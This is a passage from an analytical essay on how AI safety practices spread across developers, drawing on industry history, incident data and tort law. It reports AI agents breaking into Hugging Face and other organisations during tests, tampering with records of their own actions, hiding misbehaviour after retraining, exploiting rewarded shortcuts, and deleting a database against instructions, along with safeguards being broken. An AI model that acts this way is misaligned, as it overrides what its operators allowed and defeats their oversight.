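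Following the same firms over time removes the effect of any constant difference between them, but not of trends that already differed between the two groups. A dirty plant may still have cheap improvements to make that a clean plant made years ago. *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), in Duke University's student newspaper, the Chronicle, reports Lenox as saying that the whole industry was becoming cleaner, mainly because of public pressure and more efficient production. Anyone who looked only at member firms would have credited the programme with gains that other firms made too.

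A stronger method uses an instrumental variable, which is something that pushes firms to join the programme but has no other effect on the outcome. If firms under such pressure later do better than similar firms without it, the programme is the likely reason.

Later research on Responsible Care that accounted for self-selection found no fall in pollution at members' plants relative to other plants. In several versions of the analysis, members' toxicity-weighted air pollution per unit of output rose by 7 to 9% relative to other plants. The average plant cut this kind of pollution by about 6% a year over the same period, so membership set a plant back by more than a year's normal progress.

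Membership did, however, appear to prevent accidents, by about three a year for every hundred plants, a reduction of more than two-thirds. This estimate comes from a companion analysis of nearly 3,000 plants between 1988 and 2001. The analysis used pressure from pollution regulators as its instrument, because that pressure made firms more likely to join but had no obvious direct effect on accidents.

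A plausible explanation is that an explosion wrecks the firm's own plant and kills its own workers, while its neighbours breathe most of the pollution. If so, the same weakly enforced programme could have worked where safety served the members' own interests and failed where it mainly served other people's. For AI, this would make voluntary adoption more promising against accidents than against misuse. But this evidence comes from only one industry, and ordinary chemical accidents are much smaller than the catastrophes at issue here.

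By 2002 the chemical association had replaced its original codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme that outside parties had to verify.

These studies also suggest caution in judging the effect of the safety frameworks that AI companies publish. Anthropic has a comparatively detailed framework and leads the index, but both could result from its management's concern about risk. To isolate the effect of frameworks, researchers would need cases where companies adopted them for some reason other than carefulness, such as a law that applied to some developers but not to similar ones.

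### Would a catastrophe come from someone following best practice?

Some critics of the field's emphasis on alignment research support the second premise by arguing that if AI causes a catastrophe, the people responsible are unlikely to have been following the best safety practices of their day. Once many developers can build dangerous systems, these critics argue, some will almost inevitably be reckless or malicious, and better methods at careful companies would not restrain them. Some also argue that alignment research helps reckless developers too.

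The reasoning is persuasive for misuse, because an attacker who could download a model as capable and compliant as GLM-5.2 had little reason to struggle with a better-protected one.

This argument is less persuasive when even the best available practice is inadequate. Gleave's team took a week or two to find methods that broke the safeguards of Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 every time, and these models came from the developers that took such safeguards most seriously. Leading companies also lose control of their own systems at times. According to Chan (2026), in *OpenAI flags concerning new AI behavior*, OpenAI disclosed in July that one of its systems had hacked the AI company Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had broken into three organisations during testing. In the 2026 index, the highest grade for existential safety was a D+.

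The risk of losing control of an AI system also depends on how capable the system is, and the companies that rank highest on safety have the most capable systems. When the Future of Life Institute chose companies for the 2026 edition of its safety index, DeepSeek no longer had one of the ten most capable models, but the institute kept it in the index because of its continuing research. Despite its low safety score, DeepSeek might therefore account for only a modest share of the risk of losing control, at least until it releases another strong model.

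So q, the non-adopters' share of the risk, probably differs between threats. It may be high for misuse through open-weight models and much lower for loss of control at the frontier. Some of the risk comes from sources other than developers' safety practices. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* examines how an AI-enabled terrorist attack might come about, and considers mistakes by governments and by the distributors that host and pass on models, as well as by developers.

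Developing better safety practices could still be worthwhile even if most of the risk lies with developers who don't adopt them. Biologists designed high-containment laboratories knowing that some colleagues would go on handling dangerous pathogens under weaker precautions. No laboratory could have adopted those methods if nobody had developed them. Making the methods cheap and easy to use was a separate job from persuading or compelling laboratories to use them. The same division of labour could apply to AI, and the pessimists' argument mainly shows how much depends on persuading or compelling developers to adopt safety practices.

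### Practices that careless developers would want

Contrary to the first premise, a developer that cares little about other people may still adopt a safety practice to protect itself. A misaligned system could sabotage its developer's research, attack its computers or escape its control. If researchers publish a clear explanation of how a training method produces such behavior, or of where a common security hole lies, even an incautious developer has a reason to change its methods. Convincing demonstrations of danger might also persuade some developers to slow down.

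This reply works best when the fault harms the developer, the developer can see it, and the remedy costs less than the harm. Coding agents that cheat on tests meet all three conditions, since customers notice and complain. A model that helps a stranger with a biological weapon doesn't meet the first, because nearly all the victims are other people. The chemical industry's record on accidents and pollution fits this distinction between harm to the company and harm to others.

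When a system misbehaves, its developer can train it not to, but the system may learn to hide the behaviour instead of abandoning it. The product then works well enough to sell. Making the system reliably safe could take much more work, and a developer that acts only out of self-interest would probably not do it. Even if building a safe system took just 10% more effort than building a dangerous one, some of the many competing developers might skip the extra work.

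Gleave proposes removing that disadvantage by making safety techniques improve the product. He thinks many customers would accept a slightly less capable model if it didn't lie about having finished a task, but at present they can't see how models compare. Public measurements could change this. Artificial Analysis intends its index to help users and decision-makers choose models, and it developed the accompanying list of risks with companies including Microsoft and NVIDIA.

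However, buyers will mostly pay for safety that protects them. A bank wants an agent that doesn't delete its files or leak its data, but it gains almost nothing when the same model refuses to help a terrorist. For open-weight models, whose safeguards users can remove, Gleave instead favors protections that resist tampering, especially filtering dangerous material out of the training data. A developer would have to choose to do that filtering to protect people who will never be its customers.

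Self-interest can reduce total risk even if it addresses only part of the problem. In the five-developer example, E had a yearly risk of 5%. Suppose that 2 percentage points of this came from losing control of its systems and the rest from misuse. If self-interest led E to adopt a published remedy that halved its risk of losing control, total risk would fall by about one percentage point. That is slightly more than A, B, C and D could achieve together by eliminating their own risk.

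## Fewer accidents at mid-tier developers

An accident usually hurts the company that causes it, so even a developer that cares little about strangers has a reason to prevent accidents. Many mid-tier developers are probably willing to test their models and restrict their agents, but have few staff and little experience for the work. Leading companies and researchers can make it easier by publishing test suites, monitoring tools and accounts of what went wrong. If small teams can then prevent failures they used to miss, and some of those failures could have grown into catastrophes, total risk falls even though the least careful developers haven't changed.

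Four quantities determine how far it falls:

Proportional fall in total risk ≈ m × a × c × v

Here m is the mid-tier developers' share of total risk, a is the fraction of their risk that comes from accidents rather than misuse, c is the fraction of that accident risk at developers that adopt the new methods, and v is the fraction of catastrophic accidents those methods prevent. Suppose mid-tier developers hold 20% of the risk, half of it from accidents. If developers with two-thirds of that accident risk adopt the methods, and the methods prevent 60% of catastrophic accidents, total risk falls by 4%. The reduction is close to zero if any of the four factors is. The mid-tier share could be large simply because there are many mid-tier developers, a pattern that epidemiologists call the prevention paradox.

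### What holds these developers back

Some of the best evidence on willingness comes from companies that build software on models others have trained. In *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 people who do this work, surveyed 86 more, and compared the answers with 874 cases from a public database of AI failures.

The survey respondents rated every concern on the list above 4 out of 5 for importance, but their safety practices varied. Only five of the 16 interviewees described looking into a model's robustness or ethical problems before building on it, and some tested safety by asking the model a few random questions. One interviewee at a large company had to encrypt data before transferring it, while another, in a small team, relied on a verbal agreement that nobody would take devices holding sensitive data out of the office.

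Of the possible obstacles, respondents rated a shortage of staff and poor documentation of the underlying models highest, at 4.26 out of 5 each. They rated the trade-off between safety and performance lowest, at 3.72. These ratings are consistent with people and knowledge being scarcer than willingness to work on safety.

However, few people tell a researcher that they don't care about safety, and a company that adapts a model is very different from one that trains it. A mid-tier model developer has far more engineers than a typical respondent's employer. It also writes the kind of documentation that the respondents found so poor, so part of their problem comes from choices that model developers make. Better documentation from mid-tier developers could prevent accidents at hundreds of companies that use their models.

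A survey of business leaders reported in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) supports this. In it, 59% named gaps in knowledge as an obstacle to responsible AI, 48% tight budgets and 41% uncertainty about regulation. The share of businesses with no responsible-AI policy fell from 24% to 11% in a year, which suggests that many companies act once they can.

Some failures happen at developers that have the means to prevent them. In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok produced antisemitic abuse and praise for Hitler on the social network X, shortly after an update that relaxed its safety filters. The company already had stricter filters and chose to loosen them, so better safety guidance would not have helped. A developer that behaves like this belongs in the careless tail rather than the middle, and the mechanism described here doesn't apply to it.

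### How much known methods would prevent

The Singapore research agenda says that existing methods could have prevented "many" recent incidents, but it gives no number. Gao and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about some of the failures they studied. Their example is companies that laid off employees based only on an AI system's decision, although an international standard for managing AI calls for human oversight.

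Agents, which act on computer systems instead of just answering questions, have produced a newer kind of accident. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) catalogues 199 agent incidents. Incidents without an attacker rose from 13 of 63 in 2025 to 77 of 136 between January and October 2026, while incidents with an attacker rose only from 50 to 59. Apart from instructions planted by attackers, the most common causes were agents acting on the wrong target (23 cases) and agents having authority that nobody had checked (21 cases). Both have familiar remedies, such as giving an agent only the permissions its task requires and making it ask before any step it can't undo.

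The leading companies have had preventable accidents too. In *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, Bouke (2026) examined 22 incidents in which agents exceeded, or tried to exceed, what their operators had approved. In 19 of them, an environment that should have been isolated had an open connection to the outside. Isolating dangerous software is a routine precaution, and these organisations could afford it.

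In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI will now restrict network access during tests, isolate risky projects, alert staff within 30 minutes of a problem, and pause work automatically if nobody resolves it. OpenAI also found that its models could become more than 100 times less likely to compromise computer systems when run with the public ChatGPT's instructions and software. The company had this much safer set-up but did not use it in the tests, so even a company with plenty of staff may not use a safer method that it already has.

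Hindsight also makes accidents look more preventable than they are. An investigator who knows how an accident happened can usually name a precaution that would have stopped it, but a developer with two safety engineers has to choose among dozens of precautions in advance and may pick the wrong ones.

Stanford HAI's survey shows no sign yet that better average practice means fewer accidents. The average score for organisations' responsible-AI practices rose from 2.0 to 2.3 on a four-point scale between 2024 and 2025, but the share of organisations reporting an AI incident stayed at 8%. Among those that had incidents, the share with three to five rose from 30% to 50%. Heavier use of AI or better detection could explain this, so the figures don't show that the new practices failed.

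### Who causes the accidents

The AI Incident Database, a public archive whose editors review each submission, is the usual source for incident counts. Its annual count rose 55%, from 233 incidents in 2024 to 362 in 2025. Stanford HAI warns that the archive favours English-language news and highly visible cases, so it may well miss accidents at Chinese mid-tier developers. The OECD's automated monitor, which searches news in many languages, counted 435 incidents in January 2026 alone.

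Even the higher figures may be too low. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) describes published totals as severe underestimates, because companies have commercial reasons not to disclose incidents and the law requires reports only above a high threshold. The counts also weight every incident equally. In the AI Incident Database, the attack on Hugging Face is one entry, with 12 news reports attached, and a chatbot's embarrassing answer can be one entry too. The counts also don't adjust for how much people use AI. If use doubles, incidents may double without anyone becoming less careful.

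A more specialised collection has similar limits. In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) gathered 487 public records, including 92 safety failures that involved no attacker, 87 of which caused real harm. They caution against using such a collection to estimate failure rates. Among records in which a generative AI agent acted, 24% involved real harm, but this rose to 40% when they excluded the ten websites that supplied the most records.

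We can learn more about who has accidents from individual cases. The selection below is from Bouke, Kumar and colleagues, Stanford HAI and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

| Company | What its system did | When | Became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Deleted a live database despite repeated instructions to change nothing | July 2025 | July 2025 |
| xAI | Produced antisemitic abuse on X | July 2025 | July 2025 |
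| Anthropic | Reached a real organisation's systems during a test | April 2026 | July 2026 |
| OpenAI | Entered an Australian government data portal | June 2026 | September 2026 |
| OpenAI | Ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and copied four private code repositories | July 2026 | July 2026 |
| Meta | Hacked real systems during a test | July 2026 | August 2026 |
| Moonshot AI | Acted outside its test environment | 2026 | August 2026 |

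In these records, the most careful companies seem to have the most accidents. At least nine of Bouke's 22 incidents involved models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Only three clearly involved models from other developers. One involved Meta's Muse Spark, another Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, and the third, the deletion of a production database, matches the Replit case. That deletion was the only one of the 22 incidents to happen in ordinary use, and the rest happened in tests, evaluations or training.

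The leaders disclose more, so these numbers do not rank the companies by carefulness. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes how OpenAI asked two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine part of the July attack and gave them about 1,300 agent transcripts. They published a 91-page analysis. Mid-tier developers are not obliged to be this open about accidents in their own laboratories.

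A developer also has to notice an accident before it can disclose it. The main attack on Hugging Face peaked between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face announced a breach on the 16th. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected, and discovered only on the 20th that its own agents were responsible. According to Bouke, the breach of the Australian portal, which held data on the public health insurance scheme Medicare, happened on 18 June, OpenAI detected it on 11 August, and it became public on 24 September. Another incident, from October 2025, came to light 11 months later. If one of the best-staffed companies in the industry can miss its own accidents for weeks, a smaller company may have a short list of accidents only because it isn't looking for them.

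The leading developers also run stronger agents and give them harder, longer tasks. An agent that can't break into a well-defended network will not do so by accident. Even Britain's AI Security Institute, which exists to find dangers, had an accident in July 2026, when agents it was testing acted against real people and organisations.

The accidents of 2026 therefore suggest that leading developers currently account for a good part of the risk of losing control, and mid-tier developers for a smaller part. This may soon change, because open-weight models trail the frontier on hacking tasks by only a few months. Some mid-tier developers could be testing agents as capable as those in the July attack by early 2027. OpenAI published its lessons in August 2026, so those developers have a few months to adopt the precautions, which will prevent accidents only if they are in place before the agents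 become that capable.

### Whether small accidents lead to catastrophes

Preventing accidents such as deleted databases reduces catastrophic risk only if catastrophes have similar causes. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, proposed that for every major workplace injury there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents that hurt nobody. Safety managers often draw this as a pyramid and take the precursor view, which is that preventing the near misses at the base will also prevent the deaths at the top.

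*Why AI safety should live wherever AI is deployed* applies the pyramid to the agent incidents of early 2026 and finds that the numbers fit. This fit is weak evidence that small and large incidents share causes, because small events outnumber large ones almost everywhere, whether or not their causes are the same. When the causes differ, preventing the small events does not prevent the large ones. Only the history of particular accidents can show whether a near miss was an early version of something worse.

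The attack on Hugging Face fits the precursor view well. Axios reports that in May a team at OpenAI noticed agents using the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged related activity, and the staff on call decided the test could continue. The attack began less than two weeks later. OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting results in unintended ways, which may have reinforced the behaviour. The company conceded that some early signals could have prompted a faster response. The near misses and the attack seem to have had a common cause, and stopping the test in June would probably have prevented the attack.

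Critics of the precursor view in safety science argue that disasters often have different causes from everyday injuries. In 2005, an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers. An independent panel that later reviewed BP's refineries found that the company had mistaken falling injury rates for a sign that its processes were safe. Handrails and hard hats reduce everyday injuries without stopping a tower from overfilling with fuel, as one did at Texas City. A company that judges its safety by its minor accidents may even neglect the risk of a disaster.

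The sociologist Charles Perrow made a different objection in *Normal Accidents* (1984). In complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another, small faults can combine in ways no one foresaw, so some disasters will happen even if every part usually works. The July attack was a little like this. About 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages, and about 700 joined the attack. Testing any one agent alone could easily have missed what they would do together.

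For AI, the precursor view is fairly persuasive when the catastrophe is a serious loss of control, because the excessive permissions, poor isolation and ignored alarms that cause small agent accidents today could contribute to it later. The view is much less persuasive for misuse. Somebody who uses a model to engineer a pathogen is acting deliberately, and the model may be working exactly as its developer designed it. A mid-tier company could eliminate accidental deletions and leaks without making such misuse any harder.

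Recorded accidents might also fall because agents hide them better. According to Forlini, the agents in July tampered with the records of their own actions. If a developer trains its agents against every slip it sees, those that remain may be mainly ones it can't detect. Its incident count would then fall while the risk stayed the same.

Researchers can't yet test the precursor view properly for AI, because incident reports leave out too much. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) calls incident analysis in AI safety nascent. Of Bouke's 22 reports, nine leave unclear whether the agent could have finished its task by permitted means, and five do not mention whether it ever tried to stop. Data on how often a near miss at one developer preceded a worse accident of the same kind, there or elsewhere, would help. Without such data, the best guess is that known methods would prevent a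 smaller fraction of catastrophic accidents than of small ones.

### Accidents as warnings

Some people worry that preventing small accidents could be harmful. Visible accidents frighten voters and give governments a reason to regulate, and a law can bind developers that ignore voluntary practices. If mid-tier developers become safer, the public may see fewer warnings and regulation may come later, while the least careful developers continue as before.

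Bengio and colleagues describe the choice governments face as an "evidence dilemma". Rules made too early may lock in measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive evidence leaves people exposed. Accidents supply some of that evidence. Banking offers a precedent. In 2011, after the financial crisis, American regulators issued guidance under which every bank that relied on quantitative models had to manage the risk that those models were wrong. It covered banks whose own models had never failed, just as an AI law could cover developers that had not yet had an accident.

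In the five-developer example, suppose that D, with a yearly risk of 0.5%, is the mid-tier developer. Halving its risk lowers the total from 5.85% to 5.62%. A law that halved the risk at E, the careless developer, would lower the total to 3.38%, about ten times as large a reduction. Preventing D's accidents would therefore do more harm than good in a given year if it had more than about a one-in-ten chance of delaying such a law so that it was not in force that year. This calculation assumes that the law would work on E, and it ignores the direct damage from D's accidents, including any compensation that courts award the victims.

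The incidents of 2026 are a first test of whether accidents lead to earlier laws, and they did draw a response. In August, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, and Axios reports that other state attorneys general asked the company to preserve documents. A United Nations scientific panel treated the attack as an early warning of losing control of AI and called for incident reporting like that in aviation and medicine. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Australia's prime minister called the direct effects of the portal breach minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

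These reactions were quick, but they consisted of investigations, recommendations and plans, and they focused mainly on OpenAI. Reporting rules, the most obvious remedy, moved slowly in Washington. Hashim and Irwin reported that the responsible body did not assign an official to work on them until October. An attorney general in Alabama also has little power over a foreign developer that publishes its weights and ignores the affair. The 2026 record supports the claim that accidents attract governments' attention, but it gives much less support to the claim that this attention soon restrains the least careful developers.

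The accidents that caused the alarm also happened at a leading company. If every mid-tier developer had avoided its own accidents in 2026, the subpoena, the panel's appeal and the Australian plans would probably have followed anyway. The objection would be stronger in a country whose government pays attention mainly to accidents at home. For instance, an accident at a Chinese mid-tier developer might influence the Chinese government more than several in California.

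Governments can also get warnings without waiting for harm. Airlines report near misses so that regulators can act before a crash. If OpenAI had been required to report the alarm of 27 June, officials would have been warned before the attack on Hugging Face began. Under such a requirement, mid-tier developers could have fewer accidents without leaving governments less informed, provided they noticed their near misses and reported them honestly.

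## How common practice shapes the legal standard of reasonable care

Better practice at some developers can affect the others through the courts. A person harmed by an AI system can sue its developer for negligence, and the court then decides whether the developer took reasonable care, as the law requires. Other developers' practices are evidence on that question. A developer that adopts no safety practices may therefore become easier to sue as its rivals improve, which gives it a reason to improve too. That reason is stronger if a court has jurisdiction over the developer and can make it pay damages.

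### What a victim has to prove

These lawsuits fall under tort law, the part of civil law that compensates people for wrongful harm. Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers in the United States today.

Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test and shuts down a hospital's ventilators, injuring a patient. To win a negligence case, the patient must prove that the developer owed them a duty of care, that it breached this duty by being less careful than a reasonable developer would have been, that the breach caused the injury, and that the injury is a kind of damage the law compensates.

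Duty is usually easy to establish for physical injury. It is much narrower for purely financial or emotional harm, so a customer defrauded by a malfunctioning sales agent may have no claim, according to Ramakrishnan. Causation is hard to prove when someone misuses a model, because the developer can argue that the attacker would have got the same help from another model.

Industry custom, meaning what companies in the same business usually do, bears mainly on breach.

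### The tugboats without radios

In March 1928 the tugs *Montrose* and *T.J. Hooper*, each towing three coal barges from Virginia to New York, ran into a gale off New Jersey, and each lost a barge. The weather bureau broadcast forecasts twice a day, and four other tows had taken shelter partly because of that morning's forecast. The masters of the two tugs heard no forecasts because their personal radios did not work. The tugs' owner had not supplied radios, and only one towing company on the coast did so.

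The judge, Learned Hand, ruled against the owner anyway, in an opinion that Go Syfert's *The Tj Hooper, 60 F.2d 737 (2d Cir. 1932)* reproduces in full. Hand accepted that reasonable prudence usually matches common practice, but he wrote that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices and that courts must decide in the end what is required. The court held the tugs unseaworthy, or unfit for the voyage. Although unseaworthiness is a term of maritime law, courts still cite the case on what counts as reasonable care.

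The ruling did not make every new device compulsory. A suitable radio was cheap, was reliable if maintained, and gave warnings a crew could get no other way. The industry also had no settled custom of doing without radios, since some tugs carried them. Hand concluded that the companies that thought radios necessary "were right, and the others too slack". A court can therefore require a practice before it becomes common, and one careful company's example may be enough if the precaution is clearly worth its cost.

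### The Hand formula

Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.*, turned this comparison of cost and benefit into a formula. In January 1944 the *Anna C*, a barge carrying flour, broke loose in New York harbour, struck a tanker and sank. Nearby tugs could have kept it afloat with their pumps, but the attendant had been away for 21 hours, so nobody was aboard to notice the leak.

Hand reasoned that the owner's duty depended on the probability of an accident (P), the size of the resulting loss (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Leaving out a precaution is negligent if:

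B < P × L

If a precaution reduces the risk without removing it, the burden of taking it (B) is compared with the part of the expected loss that it prevents. Suppose a developer's agents have a 3% chance each year of doing $200 million of damage to other companies, and better isolation during tests would lower the chance to 1%. The isolation prevents an expected loss of 2% of $200 million, or $4 million a year. If the developer would have to spend $8 million a year to design and run its own isolation system, going without one is not negligent under the formula. If another company then publishes a tool that does the same job for $1 million, going without isolation becomes negligent, even though the danger has not changed.

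Courts rarely have such exact figures, and juries usually hear only a general instruction to consider what a reasonably careful person would have done. Hand also left some room for custom. He held only that somebody should have been aboard the *Anna C* during working hours, and said the harbour's custom might determine whether anyone had to stay at night.

### How adoption becomes evidence

The modern American rule appears in the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a summary of the law by the American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and scholars. Under the Restatement, as quoted in H2O's *Medical Malpractice and Proof of Negligence*, following custom is evidence of care but "does not preclude a finding of negligence". Departing from custom in a way that adds risk is evidence of negligence but does not prove it.

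Hurwitz and Lu (2026), in *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, found that in reported court decisions on technologies from railroads to digital platforms, following a standard was almost never conclusive, and breaking one was rarely enough by itself to lose a case.

A careless developer's legal position worsens gradually as other companies adopt a safeguard it lacks. While only one or two companies use the safeguard, the developer can plausibly call it experimental or too expensive. That excuse is much weaker once several competitors use it and still make money. Expert witnesses can then describe it as what competent developers do, and insurers, customers or regulators may start to demand it.

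Ramakrishnan gives an example of a practice that is partway through this process. Several developers now monitor chatbot conversations for strong signs of mental distress. If a chatbot gives a distressed user information that helps them commit suicide, and its developer had no such monitoring, the family can point to the companies that did.

According to Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, lawyers have struggled to bring negligence claims against software developers because the standard of care for software is hard to define. If certain tests and safeguards are widely used, a court can compare the defendant's conduct with them.

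Lawsuits helped speed up the adoption of X-rays in medicine. Wilhelm Röntgen first demonstrated medical X-rays in 1895, and most doctors initially saw them as little more than a toy. As Hurwitz and Lu recount, American courts soon accepted X-ray photographs as evidence in malpractice cases. Surgeons were then told to X-ray difficult cases, even if mainly to protect themselves. This gave surgeons with no interest in the technique a reason to use it, and careless AI developers might have a similar reason to use a safety test.

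Courts try to judge defendants by what people knew at the time. That a safeguard became common in 2026 is weak evidence that a developer was careless to release a model without it in 2024. Some courts, however, let claimants use a later standard to show that a precaution was already feasible.

Published safety frameworks could also become evidence in negligence cases. If a dozen companies say they test their models for help with biological weapons, a company that runs no such test looks less reasonable. Courts may also treat a company's departure from its own safety policy as evidence of negligence if the departure increased the risk, which gives company lawyers a reason to keep frameworks vague.

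### When custom protects weak practice

Custom can help a careless defendant too. If most developers test a model for a week before releasing it, a company that does the same can present its testing as normal. Raising average practice removes this defence, but an industry that settles on a poor standard strengthens it.

The danger is greatest where courts defer to the industry. In medicine, professional custom has traditionally set the standard of care, which makes it hard for a patient to argue that the whole profession is careless. Courts have occasionally overridden custom. In a 1974 case that Go Syfert mentions, Washington's highest court found ophthalmologists negligent for not testing a younger patient for glaucoma, although their profession did not require the test at that age. UNLV's *The Custom-Based Standard of Care* reports that in 2024 the American Law Institute adopted a rule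 under which doctors' customs inform the standard but do not determine it.

Courts have less reason to defer to the customs of AI developers than to those of doctors. Hurwitz and Lu point out that custom is valuable largely because it reflects what an industry has learned from experience, and AI customs are too new to reflect much. A court could therefore find brief testing unreasonable even if it is common practice. That would be easier to argue if at least one developer tested for longer, just as one towing company's use of radios helped the barge owners' case.

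### Statutes and codes as benchmarks

Breaking a statute can be stronger evidence of negligence than departing from custom. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (3d) on Torts* (2010) sets out the doctrine of negligence per se. Under this doctrine, a defendant is negligent if it breaks a safety law without an excuse, causes the type of accident the law was meant to prevent, and the victim belongs to the group the law protects. According to Lawfare, courts often treat such a violation as powerful or even conclusive evidence of negligence.

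California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Only the state's attorney general can seek the law's penalties, which reach $1 million per violation.

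New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, also requires frameworks and incident reports. Amendments brought it closer to SB 53, but its reporting deadline is 72 hours. It takes effect in January 2027.

Neither law sets a level of safety that a model must reach. According to Lawfare, an earlier California bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, spelled out a duty to take reasonable care against critical harm. SB 53 contains only a legislative finding that collective safety depends partly on developers taking due care in proportion to foreseeable risks.

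Breaking a disclosure rule may be weak evidence that a developer's negligence caused an accident. Hurwitz and Lu discuss *Brown v. Shyne*, a 1926 New York case in which a patient sued a practitioner who had no medical licence. The appeal court refused to infer negligence from the missing licence alone, because the violation had no logical connection to how well he had treated the patient. Similarly, a developer that publishes its framework late may still have tested its model properly. A developer that skips a safeguard its framework promised is in a worse legal position, because the safeguard's absence could have caused the harm.

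The EU's AI Act imposes more direct duties. It requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate their models, assess and reduce those risks, and report serious incidents (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024, *From Principles to Rules*). A voluntary code of practice describes how to meet these duties, including by writing a safety framework and protecting model weights from theft. Following the code is one way to show compliance with the Act. Each member state's law determines whether violating the Act also helps a victim win compensation.

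Schuett and colleagues observe that specific rules are easier to enforce than general principles but go out of date sooner. The negligence standard, by contrast, can rise with industry practice, but a developer may learn exactly what it required only after somebody has been hurt.

Complying with a statute usually does not protect a developer from negligence claims unless the legislature says so. Federal law can override (preempt) state law, but courts are reluctant to infer preemption merely because federal rules exist. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal those laws, but an act of Congress could override them, and a broadly worded one could also block negligence claims.

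### What early cases have decided

Courts have ruled on few of these questions for AI. In May 2025 a federal court in Florida allowed the main claims to proceed in a lawsuit that blamed Character Technologies' chatbot for a teenager's suicide. The judge declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as constitutionally protected speech. In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle this case and four related ones, so no jury decided what reasonable care required.

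In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the family of another teenager who killed himself alleges that OpenAI rushed a model to market over the objections of its safety researchers. OpenAI replied in November 2025 that it had tested the model thoroughly and built in safeguards. Ramakrishnan found no case in which an AI developer argued in its defence that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. Developers argued instead that they had taken reasonable precautions, which invites comparison with the precautions others take. California has also barred defendants from arguing that they are not liable because the AI acted autonomously.

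In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a lawsuit over a fatal crash, Tesla wanted to cite an engineering standard that classed its driving system as needing constant human supervision. The judge let the jury hear about the standard, but in August 2025 the jury still ordered Tesla to pay more than $240 million.

All these cases concern harm to a few identifiable people. They leave open what a developer owes to the victims of an AI agent that attacks computer networks or of a pathogen someone made with a model's help.

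### Four kinds of defendant

A higher standard of care affects the careless tail only if the developers in it have something to fear from a lawsuit.

Large domestic companies are the most exposed to negligence suits because they have assets, are within the courts' reach, and can be forced to hand over internal documents. Ramakrishnan cites research finding that reputational damage can deter a company more than the money it might lose. Even before anyone sues, a company's lawyers can tell managers that matching the industry's best practice offers some protection. Negligence also covers conduct that product liability may not, such as dangerous internal use, many open-weight releases, and failure to protect weights from theft. SpaceXAI, whose safety grades fell furthest between 2025 and 2026, is a large American company, so courts can reach at least some of the least careful developers.

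A small firm can lose no more than it owns. If it has $20 million, a $1 billion claim deters it no more than a $20 million claim, and its owners usually don't have to pay the rest. Insurance could help if insurers insisted on good safety practice, but a firm with little to lose has little reason to buy it unless the law or a customer requires it.

How much a foreign developer has to lose from a lawsuit depends largely on its ties to the country where the victim sues. A company that only publishes weights from abroad, with no American customers or bank accounts, may have nothing to lose in the United States. The victim would have to persuade an American court that it has jurisdiction over the company, then ask a court in the company's home country to enforce the judgment, which that court may refuse to do.

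Victims cannot sue an anonymous publisher of model weights until they identify it. They may instead sue the company that let the weights be stolen, or a website that hosted them. Such lawsuits could improve security at those companies, but they give the publisher no reason to change.

The risk-share rule illustrates how much these limits matter. Suppose non-adopters account for 90% of total risk, and fear of lawsuits would lead any developer within their reach to cut its risk by 20%. If all the non-adopters were within reach, total risk would fall by 18%. If those within reach accounted for only a third of the non-adopters' risk, total risk would fall by 6%.

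### Harms too large to compensate

A catastrophe could bankrupt even a large company. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets that could cause $200 billion of harm and can choose among three safety regimes. The table uses his figures for the regimes and adds the expected losses, in millions of dollars.

| Safety regime | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Cost plus expected harm to everyone | Cost plus developer's expected loss |
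|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2% | 4,000 | 100 |
| Basic | 10 | 1% | 2,010 | 60 |
| Advanced | 50 | 0.5% | 1,050 | 75 |
| Comprehensive | 200 | 0.1% | 400 | 205 |

The comprehensive regime is best for society. But under strict liability, which makes a developer pay for the harm it causes no matter how careful it was, the basic regime is cheapest for the developer, because the developer can't lose more than its $5 billion.

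Ramakrishnan argues that negligence gives better incentives in this case, because a developer that takes reasonable care escapes liability. If courts required the advanced regime, a developer that spent $50 million on it would owe nothing after a catastrophe. The basic regime would cost the developer more, at $60 million in total.

This advantage disappears if the standard rises too far. If courts required the comprehensive regime, a purely self-interested developer would still prefer the basic one, since $60 million is less than $200 million. A firm with only $50 million in assets wouldn't adopt even the basic regime, because it would cost $10 million and the firm's expected loss without any precautions would be $1 million. A higher standard of care can thus improve a rich developer's conduct without changing a poor one's.

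### Charging for catastrophes that did not happen

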